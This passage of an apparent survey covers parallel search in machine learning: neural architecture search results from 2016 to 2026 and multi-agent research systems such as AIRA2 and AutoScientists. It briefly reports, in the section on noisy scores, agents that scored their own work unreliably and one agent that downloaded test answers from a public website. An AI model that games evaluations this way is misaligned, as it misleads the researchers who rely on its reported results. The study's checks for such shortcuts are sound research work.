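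Xu and colleagues avoided most of the copying by training only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, and keeping the rest of each model fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of parameters, an adapter of the size they used has 65,536 parameters, 1/256 as many as the full table. This leaves much less data to copy, but each model still needs its own GPUs to generate answers and learn from them.

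A team could also run PBT on small models and use the resulting schedule for one large run. Dalibard and Jaderberg successfully reused schedules on new models of the same size. Reusing a schedule adds a second run to the sequence, and tests by Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that a schedule found in a short run may not suit a longer one.

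## Large-scale neural architecture search compared with human design

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a network's architecture, which population-based training leaves fixed. A program proposes network designs, trains them, and uses their scores to propose better ones. Between 2016 and 2019, Google researchers ran such searches on hundreds of GPUs at a time. Other researchers were improving networks by hand for the same benchmarks during those years, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

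A search has three parts. The *search space* is the set of designs the program can propose, the *search method* determines which of them to try next, and the *evaluation shortcut* estimates how good a design is without training it at full size.

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others for classifying CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. The controller built each design one choice at a time. For each layer, it chose the height, width and number of the filters (small patterns that the network matches against every part of the image) from four options each, and which earlier layers to take input from. The filter choices alone allow $64^{15}$, or about $10^{27}$, designs for a 15-layer network. Reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to repeat choices that led to accurate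 networks. Each candidate trained for only 50 passes through the data to save time.

### The record from 2016 to 2019

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, so each GPU trained only about 16 in a row. The best one misclassified 3.65 percent of the test images. DenseNet, a hand-designed family of networks, had reached 3.74 percent, and a newer version reached 3.46 percent with fewer parameters. Zoph and Le also made several design choices themselves. They chose where the network should shrink the image and had the controller design blocks of three layers at a time. After the search, they added filters to every layer of the best network, which lowered its error from 4.47 to 3.65 percent.

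Sources disagree about how long the search took. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, while *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days. The longer figure is probably right, because Zoph and Le worked on both Google papers. A 28-day search would have used about 538,000 GPU-hours, nearly eight times as many as Hugging Face used on test runs for SmolLM3's pretraining, although on much slower chips.

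Zoph and colleagues made the problem smaller by having their program design only a *cell*, a small building block, while people decided how to stack copies of it into a network. They could test cells on CIFAR-10 with little computation and then use the best ones in larger networks for ImageNet. The search took four days on 500 GPUs. The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7 percent of ImageNet's photographs correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design. SENet, a hand-designed network that was still unpublished, also scored 82.7 percent, but it needed 78 percent more computation per image. The advantage was larger among networks small enough for phones, where NASNet scored 74.0 percent and the best human design with similar computation scored 70.9 percent.

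*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) searched the same space by evolution. The program keeps 100 trained networks. It draws 25 at random, copies the design of the best one, changes one connection or operation in the copy, and trains the new network from scratch. The new network then replaces the oldest of the 100, even if the oldest is the best, so a design lasts only if its descendants keep scoring well. The winner, AmoebaNet, scored 82.8 percent at about NASNet's size and 83.9 percent after the researchers enlarged it until they ran out of memory.

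| Search | Networks trained | GPUs | GPU-hours | Searched network | Best human design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 800 | 538,000 | 3.65% error, CIFAR-10 | 3.46% error |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 | 48,000 | 82.7% correct, ImageNet | 82.7% correct |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 450 | 76,000 | 83.9% correct, ImageNet | 82.7% correct |

On a single GPU, the NASNet search would have taken five and a half years and the AmoebaNet search more than eight. Both searches used hundreds of GPUs, so each GPU trained only 40 to 45 networks one after another.

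EfficientNet, which Tan and Le published in 2019, was the clearest success of the period. They used a search only to find a small network that balanced accuracy against computation, then increased its depth, width and image resolution in fixed proportions. The largest version scored 84.3 percent, the same as an AmoebaNet with more than eight times as many parameters. A medium-sized version slightly outscored SENet while using about a tenth of the computation per image.

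The Evolved Transformer (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolutionary search to design an architecture for language tasks. The starting population included the Transformer, which people had designed two years earlier, so the search began from the best human design. In English-to-German translation, the evolved version matched the quality of the large original Transformer with 38 percent fewer parameters. At a size suitable for phones, it scored 0.7 BLEU points higher than a Transformer of the same size.

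### How much the search method contributed

If a search space contains mostly good designs, picking some at random and keeping the best might work almost as well as a clever search method, so these results do not show that a clever method is necessary.

Early papers barely tested whether their search methods beat random search. One leading method was compared with a single random architecture, and another with 24. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much compute as DARTS, one of the strongest search methods at the time. They drew designs at random and used ASHA to stop the weak ones early. In nine GPU-days, they tried more than 700 designs for CIFAR-10, and the best had an average error of 3.03 percent. DARTS reached 2.78 percent in their own test with ten GPU-days. The original comparison had put random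 search at 3.29 percent and DARTS at 2.76, so a fairer baseline removed about half of the apparent advantage.

The larger Google studies also included random search. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with 20,000 networks per run. Evolution was fastest at first, but evolution and reinforcement learning ended with similar accuracy, and both beat random search. Zoph and colleagues found that reinforcement learning beat random search by a little over one percentage point, a smaller gap than in the 2016 study. They took the smaller gap as a sign that their new search space was well built.

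*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared eight search methods on five image datasets, measuring how much each method's result improved on the average architecture in the same search space. Most methods performed about equally and seldom beat the average by much. In the space that DARTS uses, the training procedure affected accuracy much more than the choice of architecture. The overall layout, which people had fixed in advance, also mattered more than the operations the program selected. The study concludes that most of the recent gains in accuracy came from better training.

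In language modeling, better training of an old hand-designed network gained more than Zoph and Le's search did. In their original paper, their program also designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies to each word in turn. The cell lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 62.4 on a standard collection of news text, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. They allowed the controller to test 15,000 of about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible designs, or one in four trillion. But the results Li and Talwalkar collected include a network built from the LSTM, a hand-designed cell from 1997, that reached 57.3 after researchers found better ways to keep it from memorizing its training text. The searched cell scored 64.0 in a network of about the same size.

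Narang and colleagues ran a similar check on the Transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They put dozens of published changes into one codebase and trained the resulting models the same way. Most of the changes, whether found by people or programs, brought no meaningful improvement, and the Evolved Transformer was not among the clear successes. Many of the changes that did help were small, such as a different activation function (the simple formula a network applies to each number between layers). They did not retune the training settings for each change, so they may have underrated some designs, but a developer who adopts a new architecture hopes for a gain that does not depend on one team's code and settings.

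### Sharing parameters between designs

Most of the computation in the early searches went to training every candidate from scratch. Weight sharing avoids this by training one large network that contains all the candidates. Suppose each of ten layers can use any of four operations. The large network holds all 40 operations, and each training step uses one path or a mixture of paths through them. Afterward, the program can score any of the roughly one million possible paths with one test, using the parameters already trained.

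DARTS, which works this way, needed about five GPU-days on CIFAR-10, compared with 2,000 for NASNet and 3,150 for AmoebaNet. Error rates were similar: 2.76 percent for DARTS, 2.65 for a NASNet of similar size and 2.55 for AmoebaNet. The search used 400 to 600 times less compute and no longer required a large cluster. It also replaced thousands of parallel runs with a single one, because it compares designs inside one network.

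However, the scores became less reliable. The shared parameters are a compromise between all the designs, so a design can score badly with them even if it would do well with its own. The usual remedy is to run the search several times and train each winner from scratch. In one published set of four DARTS searches for a recurrent cell, the winners' perplexities ranged from 63.4 to 67.3 after retraining.

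Even retraining can give a misleading ranking if it is too short. Li and Talwalkar trained the best cells from four searches for 300 passes through the data and found them almost tied, with perplexities between 63.8 and 64.0. After 3,600 passes, the perplexities ranged from 57.8 to 58.8. The first- and last-place cells came from the same random search with weight sharing, run with different random numbers. For CIFAR-10, Li and Talwalkar found 100 passes too few to choose between finalists and used 600, which increased the compute for that stage from one GPU-day to six, more than the search itself used.

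Random search also worked well with shared parameters when its settings were chosen carefully. Li and Talwalkar used it to choose among 2,000 random cells, and its best result on the language task, a perplexity of 55.5, slightly beat the published 55.7 for DARTS. Repeating the search with different random numbers gave 56.5, so the two methods differed by less than two runs of random search did. None of the 12 recent NAS papers they checked came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

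### Where people did better

Searches were good at finding efficient versions of networks that people had already invented. NASNet and EfficientNet matched or beat the best hand-designed image networks with much less computation, especially when the network had to fit on a phone. This work suits a parallel search because it involves many small, interacting choices, a clear score, and an easily measured limit on computation.

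The larger changes in architecture came from people. Residual connections, introduced in 2015, add a layer's input to its output, which made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers. Attention lets a model draw on any part of a text while it processes a word. Researchers first added it to recurrent translation networks in 2014, and in 2017 another group removed the recurrent part and built the Transformer mainly from attention. Nearly all of today's leading language models are based on the Transformer.

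The NASNet search could not have found the Transformer with any number of GPUs, because attention was not among the operations it could choose from. Zoph and colleagues gave their program 13 operations that were already common in image networks. All were convolutions or pooling (ways of combining neighboring parts of an image), except one that passed its input on unchanged. Likewise, Zoph and Le's program could add connections that skip layers because they had built that option into the search space after residual networks succeeded. Both searches could only recombine ideas that people had already put into the search space.

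Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the search space limits results more than the search method does. Broadening the space is not a simple solution, because good designs become rarer as it grows. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured the effect of the space by comparing random search in two different spaces. For the smaller one, a language model designed a network for each task, then marked the parts that a conventional search could replace and listed several alternatives for each. The other was einspace, a much broader space built from basic operations.

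| Task | Small space, 160 designs | Broad space, 1,000 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing which language a text is in | 0.46% error | 12.99% error |
| Classifying grids of four small pictures | 11.28% error | 69.10% error |
| Predicting the result of a chess game | 33.51% error | 38.54% error |

Random search did far better in the small space, with less than a sixth as many designs. Part of the gap comes from better training settings, which the language model also chose. In the small space, evolution did no better than random search overall. Each method had the better result on three of the six tasks.

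The starting design also affected the results. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, a search that started from a standard hand-designed network ended with an error of 53.5 percent, while the language model's proposals reached 45.1 percent with the same number of tests. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the full procedure ten times on six tasks, the conventional search significantly improved the language model's design on three of them. On the spherical images, it lowered the average error from 47.4 to 45.2 percent. The networks were small enough to train on one older GPU, so these results may not hold for large language models.

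### Search with language models

A language model can write any architecture as code, so researchers no longer have to list every option in advance. However, *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) warns that the architectures a model proposes often follow a narrow set of patterns from its training data.

The largest published search of this kind is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Its language models propose architectures, write the code, train small networks and analyze the results. The system searched for linear attention architectures, starting from the hand-designed DeltaNet. Linear attention summarizes the text in a memory of fixed size, whereas ordinary attention compares every word with every other and so needs computation that grows with the square of the text's length.

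ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. Several search processes ran in parallel and shared a pool of the best designs. The pool stayed fixed for the first 200 experiments and then changed after every 50, so the search took about 33 rounds. At 20 million parameters, 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet. The researchers tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, and 105 set new records in that comparison. They trained the best five at 1.3 billion parameters. The project used about 20,000 GPU-hours.

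The best design from the search averaged 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet across 14 benchmarks, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, averaged 0.34 points higher. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points over DeltaNet on the benchmarks that had guided the search but only 0.29 on six new ones, as one would expect if some had been selected partly by luck. The finalists were also 18 to 32 percent slower to train than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 percent more memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have trained on considerably more in the same time.

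Xu and colleagues report that the number of record-setting designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and they conclude that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. This growth does not by itself show that the system learned, because the count would also rise in a straight line if every experiment had the same chance of passing a fixed standard. The steady improvement in the average loss and benchmark scores of the 50 best designs is better evidence of learning. A language model classified where the ideas in all the designs came from, and it traced 52 percent to human papers, 38 percent to the system's earlier experiments, and 10 percent to original thinking. Among the best 105 designs, the share from original thinking was only 7 percent.

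*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower search with a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sixteen agents, at most eight working at a time, tested 63 designs. Each test used roughly 100 times as much training compute as one in ASI-Arch's first stage. The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design from 2026. Every architecture received the same training compute, so slower designs were trained on less text.

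At 1.3 billion parameters, the winning design beat the baseline in every category:

| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Winning design |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Finding facts hidden in long texts | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Finding answers in real documents | 32.5% | 33.4% |

The advantage in finding hidden facts shrank from 4 percentage points at 150 million parameters, the size used in the search, to 0.4 at the larger size. Older human designs also came close on some tests, and one scored 33.2 percent on real documents.

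The history of this design shows how much of the work was sequential. One agent added a second, simpler memory to the baseline, another changed what that memory represented, and a third adjusted the size of its corrections. The next version updated the main memory first, which improved perplexity but made the other scores worse. An agent with a different specialty reconsidered that result and reversed the order, which produced the winning design in the 68th of 80 iterations. Because each change followed from an earlier design or result, a single round of 63 independent proposals would probably have missed the final combination, although someone might have guessed it at the start.

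Other recent searches arrange existing layers instead of inventing new ones. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) used a conventional search on small models to find new ways to combine layers, then scaled up the best. At 350 million to 8 billion parameters, the resulting models beat the architecture of Llama 3.2, a Transformer that Meta released in 2024, by up to about 2 percentage points on average. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI agents a similar task and a budget of 24 hours. The agents found 14 architectures, two of which improved accuracy over Llama 3.2 by 2.4 and 3.8 percent at 1 billion parameters. The second mixes attention with Mamba layers.

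Pepe and colleagues also asked 20 agents to write new attention mechanisms for long texts. These mechanisms came within 2.3 and 2.6 percent of the best human designs on two tasks but did not beat them. As in the older searches, arranging known parts worked better than inventing new ones. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that this is beginning to change with stronger models, though their winning design extends a human one and borrows its second memory from earlier work.

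### Searched designs in current models

Companies use searched architectures mainly to make existing models faster. *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA method that starts from a trained language model instead of training each candidate from scratch. The method freezes some of the model's parameters, identifies the attention layers that matter most, and replaces the others with linear attention. It then adjusts the sizes of the new layers to suit the hardware. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model matched or beat well-known open models of similar size and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast, with the largest speedups on very long texts. Because the candidates inherit most of their parameters, each experiment is much shorter, and the team has time for more rounds. People still designed the new type of linear attention that the model uses.

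NVIDIA used a related method to simplify one of the largest open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, a Transformer that people had designed. The result, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, was released in 2025 with 253 billion parameters. The method trains many replacements for each part of the model that need less compute to run and imitate the original part. These replacements do not depend on one another, so they can all train at once. An optimization program then picks the combination that best preserves quality while meeting a speed requirement. Llama-Nemotron Ultra was among the strongest open models of its time, which makes it the clearest case of architecture search in a leading model.

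NVIDIA has also searched for new small models. In *Nemotron-Flash* (2025), a 500-million-parameter model whose mix of layer types came from a search was at least 1.2 percentage points more accurate on common-sense tasks than the other designs of that size. The company's larger Nemotron 3 models, which NVIDIA (2025) describes as hybrids of Mamba and the Transformer, combine layer types that people invented. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) lists the layers of the 120-billion-parameter version as Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts. Mixture-of-experts layers use only some of their parameters for each word. NVIDIA's summary does not attribute this arrangement of layers to a search.

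Small components found by search have spread more widely than whole architectures found that way. In 2017, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched for better activation functions and found one they called Swish, which multiplies its input by a factor that varies smoothly between 0 and 1. Other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand. Llama and many other open language models now use it in their feed-forward layers. A later search at Google, published as *Primer* in 2021, found that squaring the output of an older activation function made Transformers more efficient to train, and NVIDIA adopted this change in its Nemotron models.

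AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs. In 2025, DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix calculation 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. The speedup did not change Gemini's architecture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architectures of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models contain larger parts found by automated search.

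## Research agents that run many experiments at once

The programs in the previous section searched for better architectures, while research agents can change any part of a training program. Several groups have given such agents multiple GPUs or robots and measured how much sooner the agents reach a given result.

### How the search works

A typical system keeps a store of the solutions tried so far, each a complete program with its score. A selection rule picks one to build on. A worker, an AI agent with its own GPU, then edits that program, trains the model, and sends the new version back to the store.

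Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a system of this kind that they built at Meta. It ranks the $n$ stored solutions by score and picks the one with rank $r$ with probability

$$p(r) = \frac{(n - r + 1)^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (n - j + 1)^{1/T}}$$

A low $T$ favors the best solutions. AIRA2 uses 0.2, so with ten solutions in the store, it picks the best one 45 percent of the time, the second 27 percent and the third 15 percent. In about one task in seven, the worker gets two solutions to combine. The worker can inspect the data, run small tests and fix its own bugs before submitting.

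Some experiments take much longer than others, so AIRA2, like ASHA, gives each worker a new task as soon as that worker is free. Suppose seven of eight workers need an hour for each experiment and the eighth needs five. In five hours, this method would produce 36 results, while a system that waits for all eight workers before choosing again would produce eight. The drawback is that AIRA2 has to choose each new experiment without the results of those still running on the other seven machines.

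### AIRA2 on 30 competitions

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set problem. They measured its percentile rank, so a score of 76 means it would have finished ahead of about 76 percent of the entries. The agents used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, and each task ran three times for 72 hours.

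| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight GPUs, nothing shared | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight GPUs, agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The standard errors are about 3.5 to 4 points, so the eight-GPU system clearly beat the one-GPU system, but the table shows no real difference between four GPUs and eight.

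The larger system also made better use of its computing time. It was slightly behind at first because it spent its first few GPU-hours building a varied set of starting solutions. After 24 GPU-hours, which is three hours on eight GPUs or a day on one, it led by 3.1 points. The lead grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a single worker is more likely to get stuck refining one mediocre approach.

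This advantage depended on the shared store. The fourth row of the table shows best-of-N, in which eight workers started every attempt from scratch, with no memory of their own or each other's earlier attempts, and the system kept the best result. After about nine hours, or 72 GPU-hours, it had reached roughly the level that one GPU reached in 72 hours by building on its own results, but it gained very little after that.

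One competition, on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, shows what workers lose by not sharing results. An agent had a good solution that used a separate network for each type of interaction, but the score fell when the next version also trained the networks to predict electric charges. A worker that picked up this version saw in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, and that the error was still falling. It trained a larger model for longer, and the score rose to bronze-medal level. The next version added a data-preparation method taken from a much weaker solution, and this line of work eventually reached gold. None of the other agents in the comparison had won a medal on this task. Each step needed the program or the logs from the step before, so if eight workers had each started from scratch, one of them would have had to find the whole combination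 in a single attempt.

Switching to a better language model saved as much time as adding GPUs did. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the eight-GPU system scored 71.7 after three hours, about the same as it scored after 24 hours with Gemini 3.0.

Kaggle competitions are a favorable test for parallel search because they have a clear score and known techniques usually work well on them. Many winning solutions are also public, so some may have been in the language models' training data. If so, more attempts would give an agent more chances to reproduce a good solution, which would not help with a new research problem.

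### How much time eight workers save

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the average score $P$ of $N$ workers after $t$ hours:

$$P = 100\,\frac{g}{g + 1}, \qquad g = 0.973\,\log_{10}(2.631\,t + 1)\,\log_{10}(4.854\,N + 1)$$

For 72 hours, it gives 63.0 with one worker and 78.0 with eight, close to the measured scores of 63.5 and 76.0. For three hours, it gives 41.5 and 59.6, which are also close to the measured scores.

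Eight workers match one worker's result when the two values of $g$ are equal. The factor for the number of workers is 0.767 for one worker and 1.600 for eight, so the factor for time needs to be only 0.48 times as large with eight. One worker's time factor is 2.280 after 72 hours, so eight workers need 1.093, which they reach after 4.3 hours.

| One worker | Eight workers | Speedup | GPU-hours, one worker | GPU-hours, eight workers |
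|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.7 hours | 4.3 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 24 hours | 2.4 hours | 9.9 | 24 | 19 |
| 72 hours | 4.3 hours | 17 | 72 | 35 |

By this formula, eight workers can match one worker's three-day search in a little over four hours, using half the compute. If experiments take equally long in both cases, the longest possible chain of successive experiments is a seventeenth as long. The speedup is greater for longer searches because a single worker's progress slows over time. For short searches, eight workers need more compute than one to reach the same result.

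The formula should not be used far beyond eight workers. It assumes that the score approaches 100 as the number of workers grows, and it predicts that doubling four workers to eight over 72 hours adds 3.6 points, but the measured score did not rise. The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between workers and hours, which the next section examines with other evidence.

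### Sixteen GPUs for one agent

Karpathy's autoresearch program, the source of the 700-experiment run described earlier, normally runs on one GPU. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model's error falls. In 2026, SkyPilot, a maker of software for launching jobs on many machines, gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 16 GPUs for the same task. SkyPilot's account of the run promotes its software.

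In eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results. It ran about 90 an hour, compared with about ten on one GPU. The error fell from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text. The run cost less than $300, of which about $9 was for the language model.

With so many machines, the agent began running 10 to 13 experiments at a time, often as factorial designs. In one round, it tested six model widths in five minutes, instead of the 30 it would have taken to test them one after another. It found that wider models did better up to a point and chose one twice as wide as the original. SkyPilot suggests that an agent testing one width at a time might have tried a slightly wider model, seen no gain, and moved on.

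| Experiments | Main subject | Error at the end | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | Training settings | 0.981 | 0.022 |
| 200 to 420 | Width of the model | 0.977 | 0.004 |
| 420 to 560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.975 | 0.002 |
| 560 to 700 | Optimizer | 0.974 | 0.001 |
| 700 to 910 | Combinations of settings | 0.974 | Almost none |

Three quarters of the improvement came from the first 200 experiments, which took a little over two hours at the average rate. The agent did not plan these phases in advance. It tuned the wider model only after finding that width mattered, so the run was still a sequence of about 80 rounds.

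SkyPilot reports that the parallel agent reached its best result nine times as fast as a simulated sequential agent, in eight hours instead of 72. At ten experiments an hour, a sequential agent would run 720 experiments in 72 hours, almost exactly the number of valid results in the parallel run. The 72-hour estimate therefore seems to assume that a sequential agent would need just as many experiments, even though it could use every result so far to choose its next experiment.

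A real sequential run suggests a smaller gain. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, ran the ordinary one-agent version of autoresearch on the same task. It reached an error of about 0.978 after 65 experiments, which would take six and a half hours at ten experiments an hour. SkyPilot's agent got below that error somewhere between its 200th and 420th experiments, after roughly two to five hours. The parallel agent was therefore between 1.4 and 3 times as fast, with 16 times as many GPUs. The comparison is rough because the two projects started from slightly different scores and used different setups.

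### Time lost between runs

Sixteen GPUs gave SkyPilot nine times the throughput rather than sixteen, partly because some experiments crashed or waited in a queue. The time an agent spends thinking between runs can reduce the gain much further.

Gao and colleagues measured this with AutoScientists, a system in which several agents share a log of results and discuss proposals in a forum before running them. They kept the team of agents the same and changed only the number of GPUs.

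| GPUs | Time per experiment | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 minutes | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6.4 minutes | 1.52 |
| 4 | 4.4 minutes | 2.18 |

These times fit a pattern in which about three minutes per experiment go to reasoning and file handling, and adding GPUs shortens only the remaining time. If that pattern continued, no number of GPUs would make the system much more than three times as fast. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce this overhead by letting each GPU start the next queued experiment as soon as it is free, as AIRA2 does. The overhead also matters less when training takes hours.

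Communication also adds overhead as a team grows. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents taught real two-armed robots to do precise tasks. Each agent had one robot, tested its own ideas, and could copy code from the others. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to learn to push a T-shaped block onto a target from about five hours to two, and the time to learn to insert pins into narrow holes from over 90 minutes to about 40.

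Eight robots learned a little over twice as fast. For the block task, total robot time rose from about five hours to 16. Each robot was idle for a larger share of the time because its agent was reading and summarizing the others' work. The agents' token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to their number up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight.

### Too many agents with similar ideas

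More workers help only if they have different things worth trying. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the AutoScientists team on two biomedical tasks, where higher scores are better, and on language-model training, where lower error is better.

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
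| Predicting how mutations affect the coronavirus's binding to cells | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Training a small language model | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The largest team never scored best, and on the coronavirus task, scores fell steadily as the team grew. Most entries come from a single run. On the drug task, repeated runs with nine agents varied enough that the gap between nine and 14 agents could be due to chance. The drop on the coronavirus task is much too large to be explained that way.

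On the language-model task, the teams of two, four and nine agents reached the same quality, so their round counts can be compared fairly. If the agents in each team had all worked at the same time, two agents would have needed about 26 rounds, four about 10, and nine about 8. Going from two agents to four therefore saves about 16 rounds, but going from four to nine saves only about 2 more. The team of fourteen stopped after about 4 rounds, with a worse model.

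Gao and colleagues list signs that a team is too large: agents propose the same experiment twice, rediscover ideas that have already failed, or run out of proposals. AutoScientists tries to prevent this by keeping a shared list of failed directions and having agents criticize one another's proposals before training starts. When the researchers removed the sharing and the criticism, the language model's error after about 50 experiments was 0.9833 instead of 0.9777. The score on a task about communication between cells fell from 0.924 to 0.435, but the score on the drug task barely changed.

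Sharing also made each experiment more useful. The full nine-agent team reached an error of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, about half as many as the single agent needed. The single agent eventually caught up, reaching 0.9773 after 83 experiments. But when it started from the team's best model, which was already well tuned, it found no improvements in 100 experiments, while the team found seven in 93. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and it never proposed the change that gave the team its first improvement.

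*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organizing agents on a version of the autoresearch task. In one, three workers proposed changes independently, and a coordinator tried to merge the successful ones. In the other, three specialists took turns editing one program before a single training run. All the training took place on one GPU, so the study compares results per round, not elapsed time.

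Over 50 rounds with five-minute runs, the independent workers found seven improvements and the specialists found three. But the independent workers could train up to four models per round, so they may have used almost four times the compute. Many of their improvements also came from making the same type of layer a little narrower each time, from 4 times the model's width down to 0.75 times. A single sweep over that ratio, like SkyPilot's test of six widths, could have replaced many of those rounds. The specialists' changes were more varied and often altered several parts of the model together, but their code crashed more often. Both teams used fairly weak language models, and stronger ones might produce less repetitive changes.

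### Noisy and false scores

Workers rely on a solution's score when they build on it, so one wrong score can misdirect the whole team. In the version in the last row of the AIRA2 table, each agent chose its own test data and reported its own score, as in many earlier systems. With eight GPUs, this version made no progress after the first day and had reached only 56.3 after 72 hours, well below the 63.5 that one GPU reached with reliable scoring.

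The standard version of AIRA2 sets aside 20% of the labeled data before the search begins. It uses half to score solutions during the search and half to choose the final one, and the agents never see the answers. Scores on new data kept improving even when the researchers used the same data to guide the search and choose the final solution. They concluded that the earlier decline came mainly from lucky data splits and faulty scoring, and that the agents had not overfitted to the test data.

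One fault was a small programming error in an agent's code, which stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to read numbers. As a result, the function returned an error of zero, a perfect score, for any predictions. With AIRA2's selection rule and ten solutions in the store, workers would build on this worthless program 45 percent of the time.

Hiding test data does not stop agents from finding the answers elsewhere. On another set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but a manual check found problems with five of them. In the worst case, an agent had downloaded the test answers from a public website. A wider search gives agents more chances to find shortcuts like this and leaves people with more results to check.

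Noise matters most late in a search, when the remaining improvements are small. Gao and colleagues estimate that on the language-model task, repeating a run with a different random seed changes the error by about 0.0007 (one standard deviation). The best of five equally good settings would therefore look about 0.0008 better than their average by chance. SkyPilot's agent found its largest late improvement, about 0.001, by comparing five values of one optimizer setting. AutoScientists repeats an experiment with a second seed when the gain is small enough to be noise, which adds a run and some delay only in doubtful cases.

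Parallel machines can also differ in speed. SkyPilot's agent had 13 GPUs of one type and three of a faster type, which completed more training steps in five minutes. The same program scored about 0.005 better on the faster GPUs, a larger difference than any improvement after the first 200 experiments. The agent detected this without being told and began to screen ideas on the slower GPUs and retest the best two or three on the faster ones, which sometimes reversed the ranking. SkyPilot reports that the 0.975 in its third phase came from the faster GPUs, so some of the late progress may be due to the hardware.

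### When one experiment takes days

Eight hours were enough for about 80 rounds of five-minute experiments, but a single cycle from idea to result often takes three to seven days for the large recommendation models that choose what people see online. At that pace, a project that ran one cycle at a time would complete only about 50 to 120 a year. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses agents to work on several ideas for such models at the same time.

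Each idea has its own record in a shared store, and different ideas can be at different stages on different servers. If a server restarts during a training run, another agent can read the record and continue. Before proposing an idea, the agents check earlier experiments to avoid repeating one.

The system cuts the time a researcher spends setting up, monitoring and repairing each experiment from hours or days to minutes. The attention one idea used to need is now enough for more than a dozen, which makes it practical to run them in parallel. Individual experiments do not run faster, and Li and colleagues did not compare total project times. The agents also learned from technical failures. On one model, the average number of repairs per experiment fell from 4.0 to 0.5 over 31 experiments, with a temporary rise after engineers changed the baseline model.

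That change of baseline exposed a risk of testing many ideas against the same model. Six ideas in a row that had improved the old baseline failed on the new one. The agent concluded that the new baseline already captured the information those ideas added, and turned to ideas designed for the new model.

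## Many short lines of experiments or one long one

Adding agents or GPUs to a search usually adds experiments too, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from breadth itself. Several 2026 studies avoid this by fixing the total number of attempts and varying only how many run one after another.

### Dividing 256 attempts

In *Frontier-Eng*, Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve working engineering designs, such as a charging schedule for a battery. A simulator or another fixed program scored every attempt. For ten of the 47 tasks, they gave 256 attempts to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and divided these among one to 16 lines. The model could build on earlier attempts in the same line but not on those in other lines, and only the best design counted.

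| Lines | Attempts per line | Share of best score | Relative time |
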